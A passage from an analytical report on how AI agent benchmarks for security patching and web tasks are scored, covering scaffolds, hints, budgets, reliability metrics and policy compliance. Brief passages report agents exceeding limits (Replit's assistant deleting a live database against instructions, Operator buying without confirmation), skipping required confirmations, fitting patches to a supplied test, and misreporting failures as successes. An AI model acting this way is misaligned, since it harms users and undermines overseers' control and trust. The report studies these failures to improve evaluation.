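Scores also vary by programming language. On CWE-bench, the best score was 75.0% for C and C++ and 58.6% for Python. Many earlier repair benchmarks cover only C and C++, so if the pattern holds elsewhere, their scores could overstate how well agents repair software in other languages. However, the team may have planted different flaws in each language, so the gap doesn't show that Python itself is harder for agents.

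The benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues covers 185 types of flaw, a small part of the CWE list, whose latest version has 956 active types. They place 694 of the active types in the ten groups that their benchmark covers, and they have tasks for 183 of those, or 26%. (The other two types in the benchmark are no longer active.) Coverage is 50% for injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as a command, but only 16% for access control flaws.

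The benchmark leaves out the other 262 types, often because no attack could confirm that a repair worked. For instance, a missing warning may lead a user to make a dangerous choice, but whether a new warning works depends on how people react to it. The list also includes 102 weaknesses in hardware design, which the team thinks it could add by testing simulated circuits.

Every program in CWE-bench has a planted flaw, so an agent that always assumes something is wrong will always be right. The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents report flaws in sound code, which matters to maintainers because they have to investigate each report. A tester could measure this by adding programs without known flaws and counting how often the agent changes them, although a few of those changes might fix flaws nobody had noticed.

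Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues work at the company Collinear AI, and the project offers to test agents on its private tasks. The company therefore has an interest in the benchmark's success.

### Security work before and after the patch

Repair benchmarks usually give an agent one program to fix, but a security team has to decide what to fix first. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the US National Vulnerability Database published 40,009 new entries in 2024, 38% more than the year before. A flaw's urgency depends on whether the organisation uses the affected software, whether an attacker can reach it, and what data it holds. A benchmark could ask an agent to rank flaws, but the correct order would differ between organisations.

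A patch doesn't protect anyone until the people who run the software install it. The fix for Heartbleed, for example, took only a small change to OpenSSL's code, but website operators then had to install the new version, replace encryption keys that attackers might have stolen, and often ask users to change their passwords. An agent could write that fix perfectly without doing any of this other work.

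Some security problems don't need a code change. For example, a company might leave a folder of customer records open to the internet by choosing the wrong setting. To fix this, an agent would have to find out who needs access and change the setting without locking them out. PatchEval and CWE-bench test changes to code, so their scores don't directly measure whether an agent can make this kind of repair.

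Incident response, the work of dealing with an attack that has already happened, resembles these tests even less. A team may need to disconnect an infected computer, keep evidence, and find out what the attacker copied. Disconnecting too much may stop the business from operating, but waiting too long may let the attacker reach other machines. A tester could simulate such an attack, but would have to decide in advance how much disruption is acceptable.

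### Evidence from real use

There is much less evidence about how well agents do this work for real maintainers and users. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge doesn't provide it, because the challenge used planted flaws, and the people who later reviewed patches for Team Atlanta weren't the maintainers responsible for the code.

A maintainer's decision to accept a patch would be better evidence that it is useful. Projects that use AI to repair working software, such as Google's CodeMender and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, could supply this evidence. They would need to report how many patches were submitted as well as how many were accepted, since 70 acceptances would be an excellent result from 80 submissions but a poor one from 700. We would also need to know how many patches people rejected before submission and how much they changed the rest.

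Some official fixes were found to be incomplete during the work on CyberGym, so acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct. A useful study would check accepted patches again some months later and record whether anyone had bypassed them or had to undo them because they broke something.

Studies of web agents have a similar gap. Ye and colleagues recorded people while a human assistant carried out their instructions, and the models only saw the recordings afterwards. The ten participants, whose average age was 20, worked on tasks that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o's help. *Odysseys* takes its tasks from real browsing sessions, but the people who did the browsing don't judge whether an agent's result would have satisfied them.

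Researchers could measure usefulness directly by letting people use an agent for their own errands over several weeks and recording how often they accepted the result, how long they spent checking it, and what they lost when the agent made a mistake. Such a study would be hard to repeat exactly, and its results would depend on who took part. But it would include the logins, payments and unclear requests that benchmarks usually leave out.

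## How scaffolds, hints and budgets move a score

A model's score on a fixed set of tasks depends on the scaffold, what the tester tells the agent, and how many steps or dollars the agent may use. Any of these can change the score by as much as a new generation of models does.

### One model in several scaffolds

Shen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on PatchBench in four scaffolds, with the same $5 limit per task. Two of the scaffolds, Codex and OpenHands, are general-purpose, and the other two, Buttercup and RoboDuck, competed in DARPA's contest. The team also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two general-purpose scaffolds.

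| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The model company's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| Buttercup | 42.7% | Not run |
| RoboDuck | 29.6% | Not run |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved twice as many tasks in Codex as in RoboDuck. RoboDuck ends the run if a patch doesn't apply and it has no other on record, and it lets the model give up when the model isn't confident. Buttercup produced no patch in 23.5% of tasks because its search component failed to find the relevant code. These failures are weak evidence of how well the model can repair software.

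The six models tested in OpenHands scored between 31.5% and 58.2%, a range of 26.7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores across four scaffolds had a slightly larger range, 29.6 points, but its scores in Codex and OpenHands were only one point apart. The choice between general-purpose scaffolds mattered more for Opus 4.8, which scored 8.9 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. That is almost as much as the 9.9 points gained by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.8 in OpenHands.

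The scaffold also affects how the two models compare. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 4.8 by 10.3 points when both run in OpenHands, but by only 2.4 when each runs in its own company's software, Codex or Claude Code. The 2.4-point gap is the relevant one for someone choosing between those two products. Running both models in OpenHands removes the difference in software, although OpenHands may suit one model better.

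On the 63 contest crashes, Team Atlanta found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. The team tested all five models both in GitHub's Copilot, which can run models from several companies, and in the scaffold made by each model's own company. Switching scaffolds usually changed the result by only a few patches, while replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 brought a clear improvement. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both did better in Copilot than in their own companies' scaffolds. However, the team ran each combination only once, and Copilot received an update partway through the study.

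### SeeAct and Browser Use

For web agents, the best evidence comes from Princeton's leaderboard, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Its results pages cover the same ten model settings on the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web for both *Browser-Use* and *SeeAct*, which works mainly from screenshots. The table gives each success rate with the cost of the full run.

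| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 42.3% ($171) | 32.0% ($736) |
| o3, medium reasoning | 39.0% ($259) | 29.0% ($372) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% ($246) | 40.0% ($1,577) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high reasoning | 36.7% ($326) | 39.3% ($1,610) |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 32.0% ($229) | 20.0% ($298) |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 31.7% ($162) | 18.3% ($201) |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% ($271) | 36.3% ($237) |
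| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 30.3% ($368) | 39.3% ($1,152) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% ($292) | 38.3% ($926) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% ($5) | 29.0% ($9) |

The two scaffolds have similar average scores, 33.4% for SeeAct and 32.2% for Browser Use. But individual models' scores differ by up to 13 points between them, and the ranking of models changes. GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4 by nearly six points in SeeAct but loses to it by eight in Browser Use. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Claude models tend to do better in Browser Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 is an exception.

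The costs are less certain. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct, for a similar score. But in October 2026, Princeton HAL announced that it had counted some usage twice, which doubled the reported cost of some runs but not others. It has not yet corrected the figures. The true ratio could be as low as about 5 or as high as 18, depending on which of the two runs the error affected. The reported costs also leave out the discounts companies give when a model rereads the same text.

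On WebArena-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in GenericAgent, a simple scaffold for browser research, and 48.0% in the coding agent OpenCode. The two set-ups also gave it different tools for sound and video, and Kerboua and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to the model or scaffold alone. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports a similar gap on the original WebArena for GPT-3.5, a much older model, which scored 8.9% with almost no added software and between 22.0% and 29.1% in more elaborate scaffolds.

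### What the agent knows before it starts

Testers can also change a score by giving the agent more information. In two controlled experiments, Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the OpenCode scaffold on the same bugs and changed only what the agent received.

In the first experiment, the agent tried to fix all 112 bugs with and without instructions for building and testing the project. The second experiment added a proof of concept (PoC) to the instructions. In the Go projects, the PoC was a short, readable program that called the faulty function. In the C and C++ projects, it was a raw input file, and the agent received only its location.

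| Information added | Language | PoC check | Developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | C/C++ (25 bugs) | 72.0% to 92.0% | 28.0% to 36.0% |
| Build and test instructions | Go (62 bugs) | 72.6% to 69.4% | 40.3% to 41.9% |
| Build and test instructions | Rust (25 bugs) | 80.0% to 84.0% | 56.0% to 56.0% |
| Readable PoC program | Go (62 bugs) | 69.4% to 95.2% | 41.9% to 48.4% |
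| Raw PoC file | C/C++ (25 bugs) | 92.0% to 92.0% | 36.0% to 36.0% |

Go and Rust projects nearly all use the same few commands for building and testing, so an agent can work them out for itself. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, and Le and colleagues think this is why the instructions helped there. The explanation is plausible, but the 20-point gain amounts to only five bugs. Even if all five changes went in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16:

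$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

The Go result is much stronger. The readable PoC program raised the number of passes from 43 to 59. It gives the agent the name of the faulty function and an example of how to trigger the flaw, and the grader later runs the same program as its test. The developers' tests, which the agent didn't receive, passed for only four more bugs. The agent therefore improved much more at passing the test it had been given than at fixing bugs the way the developers wanted.

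Le and colleagues conclude that a readable PoC helps more than a raw file. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the two formats were tested on bugs in different programming languages. Agents working on the C and C++ bugs had already passed 23 of 25 PoC checks, leaving little room for improvement, and their bug descriptions included crash reports that pointed to the fault. A tester would have to give agents both kinds of PoC for the same bugs to isolate the effect of the format.

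None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed controls the format of the proof of concept or measures how much the build instructions contribute to the score. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same flaws and publish quite different scores without either making a mistake.

The same hint can also help one model and hurt another. When Zhou and colleagues told agents to stop if a WebArena task seemed impossible, GPT-4's score fell, but GPT-3.5's rose from 6.16% to 8.75%. Nearly all of that gain came from the 36 impossible tasks. GPT-3.5 recognised 21 of them with the hint and three without it. The hint cut GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from more than eight points to about three.

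The site hints in the prompts of SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent go much further. Measuring their effect would require rerunning one of these systems without them, and none of the four teams seems to have published such a run. NEC's cotomi Act got the highest WebArena score with hints only about the answer format, so site hints aren't necessary for a high score. But its model and scaffold differ from those of the other four, so we can't tell from its score how much the site hints helped them.

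### Limits on steps, money and time

A step limit matters most when tasks are long. *Gym-Anything* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on long computer tasks and raised the limit from 50 to 2,000 steps.

| Maximum steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 6.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |
| 2,000, with a second agent checking the work | 14.0% |

Most of these tasks probably need more than 100 steps, so a test with a 50-step limit would have missed most of what the agent could do. The checking agent helped further without a higher limit, probably because the first agent sometimes stopped before finishing.

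Shen and colleagues raised the PatchBench spending limit from $5 to $25 per task for three agents, and scores hardly improved. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 gained 1.4 points, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.3.

However, the agents didn't spend five times as much. Codex had reached the $5 limit on only 14 of 213 tasks (6.6%) and had stopped by itself on the rest, so a higher limit could have raised its score to at most about 66%. The experiment shows that $5 was enough for the way these agents work, but it didn't test what they would achieve if their scaffolds made them keep checking and revising their patches.

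More reasoning before each action doesn't reliably raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 of them. That is close to the half we would expect by chance if the setting had no effect. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to larger budgets.

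A time limit can penalise an agent for a fault in the test set-up. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code was taking far longer than its commands needed. It was sending each command to a second, smaller Claude model for a safety check, but their software had no connection to that model. Each check timed out after about two minutes, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway. An agent that ran 30 commands would lose about an hour, and a benchmark with a time limit might record this as a failure of the model.

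### Choosing among several candidates

Testers can also use more computation by having the model propose several actions, from which one is chosen. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two web benchmarks. In one version, the agent carried out the most common proposal at each step. In another, the same model compared five proposals and picked one. The team also had the model make that choice 10 or 20 times and used the most common pick.

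| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| Vote among 5 proposals | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Vote among 20 proposals | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Model chooses among 5 | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Vote among 10 such choices | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| Vote among 20 such choices | 42.0% | 29.3% |

Voting among 20 proposals used about 20 times as many tokens as a single proposal. It raised the score on WebArena-Lite by four points but lowered it on Online-Mind2Web, probably because slightly different versions of the same good action split the vote. Letting the model choose among the proposals worked better on Online-Mind2Web, and the best version gained eight points using about 12 times as many tokens as a single proposal. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from single runs judged by a model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

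Letting the model choose can also do harm, because it sometimes rejects an action on which nearly all the proposals agree. Lee and colleagues therefore measured how far ahead the leading action was:

$$\Delta_t = p_t(a^{(1)}) - p_t(a^{(2)}),$$

where $p_t(a^{(1)})$ and $p_t(a^{(2)})$ are the shares of proposals for the two most common actions at step $t$. If nine out of ten proposals click the same button and one clicks another, $\Delta_t$ is 0.8, and the agent simply clicks it. If the proposals split four, three and three, $\Delta_t$ is only 0.1, and the model makes the choice. With this rule, or a similar one based on how widely the votes spread, the agent did better than with plain voting and used fewer tokens.

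Team Atlanta collected patches for the same crash from three to ten agents, kept those that passed the automatic checks, and asked GPT-5.3 Codex in Copilot to pick the best. The selector received no reference patch and no human verdicts. On crashes where at least one agent had produced a wrong patch, its picks were correct more often than the best single agent's patches for nearly every group size, and equally often for the rest.

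Three candidate patches gave the best results on average, and generating more added cost without reliably helping. This measure counts a success only when the selector picks a correct patch, whereas pass@k counts one if any candidate is correct. The best single agent is also a demanding baseline for the selector, since a maintainer wouldn't know in advance which agent would do best.

Different agents make different mistakes, so running three may be a better use of money than raising the limit for one. But Team Atlanta and Shen et al. used different flaws and checks, and neither compared the two options directly. Combining agents also isn't enough by itself. Atlantis uses several patching agents and could spend up to $20 per PatchBench task, but it solved fewer tasks than Codex did with $5.

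### Splitting a rise between model and scaffold

When a new record uses both a new model and a new scaffold, a tester can separate their effects by changing one at a time. Write $q(m,s)$ for the success rate of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, with the same tasks, grader, information and budget. If the old record used $m_0$ and $s_0$ and the new one uses $m_1$ and $s_1$, the rise is

$$q(m_1,s_1)-q(m_0,s_0)=\underbrace{q(m_1,s_0)-q(m_0,s_0)}_{\text{new model}}+\underbrace{q(m_1,s_1)-q(m_1,s_0)}_{\text{new scaffold}}.$$

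Splitting a score gain between a new model and a new scaffold requires one extra run, with the new model in the old scaffold. A tester can also change the scaffold first, which requires running the old model in the new scaffold. The split is meaningful if both orders give similar results.

On Princeton's leaderboard they don't. The best score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 39.3%, in Browser Use, and the best for GPT-5 is 42.3%, in SeeAct. The rise is three points:

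| Order of changes | Effect of the model | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | −7.3 points | +10.3 points |
| Scaffold first | +12.0 points | −9.0 points |

Either change alone would have lowered the score, but together they raised it by three points, so neither GPT-5 nor SeeAct accounts for the gain by itself.

On PatchBench, the score rises by 16.9 points between GPT-5 in OpenHands and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Changing the model first adds 15.9 points, and then changing the scaffold adds one. Shen and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 in Codex, so we can't tell how much each change would add if the scaffold changed first.

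| Series | Several models in one scaffold | One model in several scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (Princeton HAL) | Yes, ten settings in each of two scaffolds | Yes, for all ten |
| PatchBench (Shen and colleagues) | Yes, six models in OpenHands | Yes, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 |
| 112 bugs (Le and colleagues) | Yes, three Claude models in OpenCode | No |
| AIxCC crashes in 2026 (Team Atlanta) | Yes, five models in Copilot | Yes, for all five, but only as a chart |
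| WebArena-Pro (Kerboua and colleagues) | Yes, eight in GenericAgent and three in OpenCode | Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different media tools |
| WebArena records, 2023 to 2026 | No | A few pairs, with different hints |
| Cybench, 2024 to 2026 | Not across the whole rise | No |

The effect of better models is therefore hardest to separate from other changes in the scores that span the longest periods. On Cybench, the model, tools and number of attempts all changed between the 17.5% score in 2024 and the later scores. Team Atlanta's comparison with 2025 used the same crashes and procedure, but even there more than the model changed. The earlier test ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in version 1.0.88 of Claude Code, while the 2026 tests used version 2.1.25 or other scaffolds. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the newer version would show how much of the improvement came from the software.

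## From average success to reliability

Even when one team tests every agent under the same conditions, each score is an average. An agent that scores 64% might repair the same 64% of flaws every time, or it might have a 64% chance of repairing each flaw. In the first case, users can learn which jobs to give it, but in the second they have to check all its work.

A tester can find out which is true by running each task several times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the measure pass^k for this purpose. Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts at each of $T$ tasks and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$. Then

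$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{c_i}{n}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task. The four attempts form six possible pairs. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 for this task is 1. Only three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5.

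| Measure | What it tells a user | When it is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How likely one attempt is to succeed | The agent gets one try |
| pass@k | How likely at least one of $k$ attempts is to succeed | Someone can recognise the successful attempt |
| pass^k | How likely all $k$ attempts are to succeed | Every attempt takes effect, and nobody checks it |

Pass@k suits capture-the-flag tasks, because it is easy to check whether a flag is correct. It is less useful for patches, since a maintainer with four different patches may not know which one is right.

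τ-bench imitates customer service, where the same kind of request comes in again and again. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle, and the agent has to follow the shop's rules and make the right change in its database. The simulated customer words the request differently each time. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the 115 shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. That is a poor result for a shop, though far better than the 2% we would expect if every task had the same 61% chance ($0.61^8$). GPT-4o could do some of the tasks nearly every time.

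### Which flaws an agent repairs every time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at each of the 250 tasks in CWE-bench, where agents look for planted flaws and repair them. The table shows how many tasks each of three agents passed every time, sometimes or never. It also shows the numbers we would expect if GPT-6 Astra had the same 64.2% chance of passing every task.

| Result of four attempts | Expected with equal chances | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
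|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 42.5 | 138 | 132 | 92 |
| Some passed | 203.4 | 44 | 66 | 92 |
| None passed | 4.1 | 68 | 52 | 66 |

If Astra had the same chance of passing every task and its attempts were independent, it would pass all four attempts on $0.642^4 \approx 17\%$ of tasks. It actually passed all four on 55.2%. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, with about 76% of failed attempts coming from the 68 tasks it never solved.

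Opus 5.5 has a higher average than Astra, 67.1%, but it passed all four attempts on six fewer tasks. Over 1,000 attempts, it succeeded about 29 more times. It had 24 fewer successes than Astra from tasks passed on every attempt and about 53 more from tasks passed on only some attempts, so its lead comes entirely from tasks on which it is unreliable.

A team that can test patches thoroughly might prefer Opus, because retrying helps it more. Its pass@4 is 79.2%, compared with 72.8% for Astra. A team that wants to leave an agent unattended might prefer Astra, although another round of attempts could easily reverse its lead of six tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of passing a task passes all four attempts 41% of the time, so Astra would presumably fail some of the 138 tasks it passed four times if it tried them more often.

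DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a pass@4 of 73.6%, slightly higher than Astra's, and costs $0.04 per attempt compared with Astra's $3.87. But it passed all four attempts on only 92 tasks. It would be a bargain for someone who could pick the correct patch out of four. CWE-bench's graders can do that, but a maintainer often can't.

When an agent repeatedly fails to fix a flaw, switching to another agent may work better than trying again with the same one. Opus solved at least once 33 of the 68 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 of the 52 that Opus never solved.

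### 6,080 patches for six flaws

On CWE-bench, an agent gets the same instructions in all four attempts, but real instructions vary, and some are wrong. The password manager company 1Password varied the instructions in an experiment it describes in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

Its researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws in software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some with wrong information about its cause or fix, and used three versions of the working environment. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 20 attempts at every flaw with each combination of prompt and environment, which gives 540 patches per model and flaw and 6,480 in all. The researchers then removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

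Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing anything else that mattered. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

The share of clean fixes was 31% with only correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance about the cause or the fix. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to it but left the dangerous code in place. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, both models often filtered suspicious characters out of the input before it reached an unsafe component, when the right fix was to replace the component. 1Password counts only 17% of all patches as robust fixes.

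The large number of patches makes the 26.0% look more precise than it is. If all 6,080 were independent samples of security repair, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. But they cover only six flaws, and success varied considerably from one flaw to another. If the six success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, for instance, the standard error for flaws of this kind would be

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 8 \text{ points},$$

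and more attempts at the same six flaws would hardly reduce it. The researchers also chose flaws that needed changes in several places, so the result doesn't apply to simple ones. And the 26.0% depends on how many of the prompts were misleading. The experiment is better evidence about guidance, because the same flaws appear on both sides of that comparison.

The grading is another reason to doubt the results. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is a hostile blog post, but it quotes weaknesses that 1Password's researchers recorded in their own paper. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their verdicts matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The Linux developers' first fix for one flaw contained a bug, and 248 of the 783 patches for that flaw repeated it. The grading models, which had the faulty fix as their reference, flagged the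 bug in only 24 of those 248.

Mistakes like these inflate the share of clean fixes, but graders this inaccurate may also have rejected good patches. The post also gives a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, while the company's own summary gives 31%. The two figures may count different prompts or outcomes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers didn't ask people to fix the same flaws, so we can't tell whether a human programmer would do better than 26%, though the Linux developers themselves needed two attempts.

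### How errors add up over long tasks

Most agent tasks take many steps, and a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 67% of 20-step tasks but only 45% of 40-step tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software, security and reasoning tasks and records how long each task takes a person. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant rate of failure $\lambda$ for every minute that a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

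$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of half-hour tasks would complete 64% of one-hour tasks. The longest task that it can complete with probability $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

For 80% success, this is about a third of $T_{50}$. For 99%, it is about one seventieth.

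The model fitted METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a $T_{50}$ of 59 minutes. From that, the model predicts 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Ord had not yet compared the curves with a formal statistical test, and he didn't claim that the model would hold for other kinds of task.

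People didn't fit the model as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant rate of failure they should have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that the results pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

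In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. With $k=1$, the rate of failure is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. The difference matters a great deal for short, reliable tasks, as the table shows for an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

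| | Constant rate ($k=1$) | Falling rate ($k=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success rate on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it gives a task length for 99% success about 20 times as long as Hamilton's does. We therefore can't use the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time to work out when it becomes dependable.

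A falling curve also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility that Ord had raised in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a constant rate of failure on every task, but its half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it completes 45% of one-hour tasks:

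$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(2^{-1/4} + 2^{-4}\right) \approx 0.45 .$$

Squaring this success rate would give 20% at two hours. The actual figure is 36%, because nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

We can distinguish the two explanations by running each task twice. If the failure rate is constant during a task, the chance of succeeding both times is $e^{-\lambda t}\times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. This still holds when we average over easy and hard tasks, so pass^2 at one hour should equal pass@1 at two hours. In the example, both are 36%. If the failure rate falls during a task, pass^2 at one hour will be lower than pass@1 at two hours, and if it rises, pass^2 will be higher.

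In METR's data, agents repeat their successes more often than a constant failure rate predicts. At a constant rate, a task would have to be four times shorter for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row rather than once. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, it had to be only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter on average. Zhao's own analysis found no evidence of a falling rate for any model, and it suggests a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the sign of a rising rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people.

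Zhao's work is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that longer tasks include the same mix of easy and hard tasks as shorter ones. Attempts that ran on the same faulty server would also agree more often for reasons unrelated to the task. Even a real rise could occur either because early mistakes cause later ones or because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. A tester would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

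### Whether consistency has kept pace

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases, although accuracy had risen. Their overall reliability score averages how consistent an agent is between attempts, how well it copes with changes such as reworded instructions or a tool that stops responding, and how well its stated confidence predicts success.

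We shouldn't take this to mean that agents have hardly gained any tasks that they can do dependably. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, so they defined the consistency of outcomes as

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} q_i\,(1-q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeed. A task counts as fully consistent if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as fully inconsistent if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails at everything gets a perfect score. If an agent's chance on a task rises from 10% to 90%, its consistency is 0.64 both before and after, but the chance that it succeeds four times in a row rises from nearly zero to 66%. Pass^k would show that improvement, while this part of the reliability score would not.

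On CWE-bench, the agents also rank differently by consistency than by average success. The counts in the table above imply that Astra's consistency is between 0.82 and 0.87 and Opus's is between 0.74 and 0.80.

Predictability may be more useful to users than consistency. If an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence, and on nearly all of those for which it states 99%, users can accept the 99% results and check the rest. If the agent had the same overall success rate but always stated 95% confidence, users couldn't tell from its confidence which results to check.

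### What kind of failure it was

A success rate counts every failure as zero, whatever its consequences, so an agent with a higher success rate can still waste more of the user's time. Suppose a failure wastes five minutes if the user notices it and five hours if not. An agent that fails 20% of the time but always reports it then wastes one minute per task on average, while an agent that fails only 5% of the time but reports half of those failures as successes wastes almost eight.

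Some failures also can't be undone outside a benchmark. If an agent deletes the wrong record on a self-hosted test website, the tester can reset the site, and the mistake counts as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases from real use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. A wrong patch is easier to reverse if someone catches it in review, but one that passes every check may leave software open to attack for months.

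Rabanser and colleagues measure harm by using a model judge to look for broken rules and giving each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those violations. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes minor harm in 4%. Because an average can hide rare but severe harm, they leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

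### Success within policies

An agent can also complete a task in a way its user would not have allowed. On τ-bench, the rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step can still pass, because the grader checks only the final database and the information in the agent's replies.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) counts such attempts as failures. Its 375 tasks take place on a code-hosting site, a shop's administration panel and a program for managing customer records. Each task comes with policies, 3,057 in all. An agent may have to ask before it deletes a record, stay out of the financial reports, or leave a field empty when it doesn't know the answer. If policies conflict, the organisation's rules override the user's wishes, so a new code project stays private even when the user asks for a public one.

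Their main measure is completion under policy, or CuP:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[V_t = 0],$$

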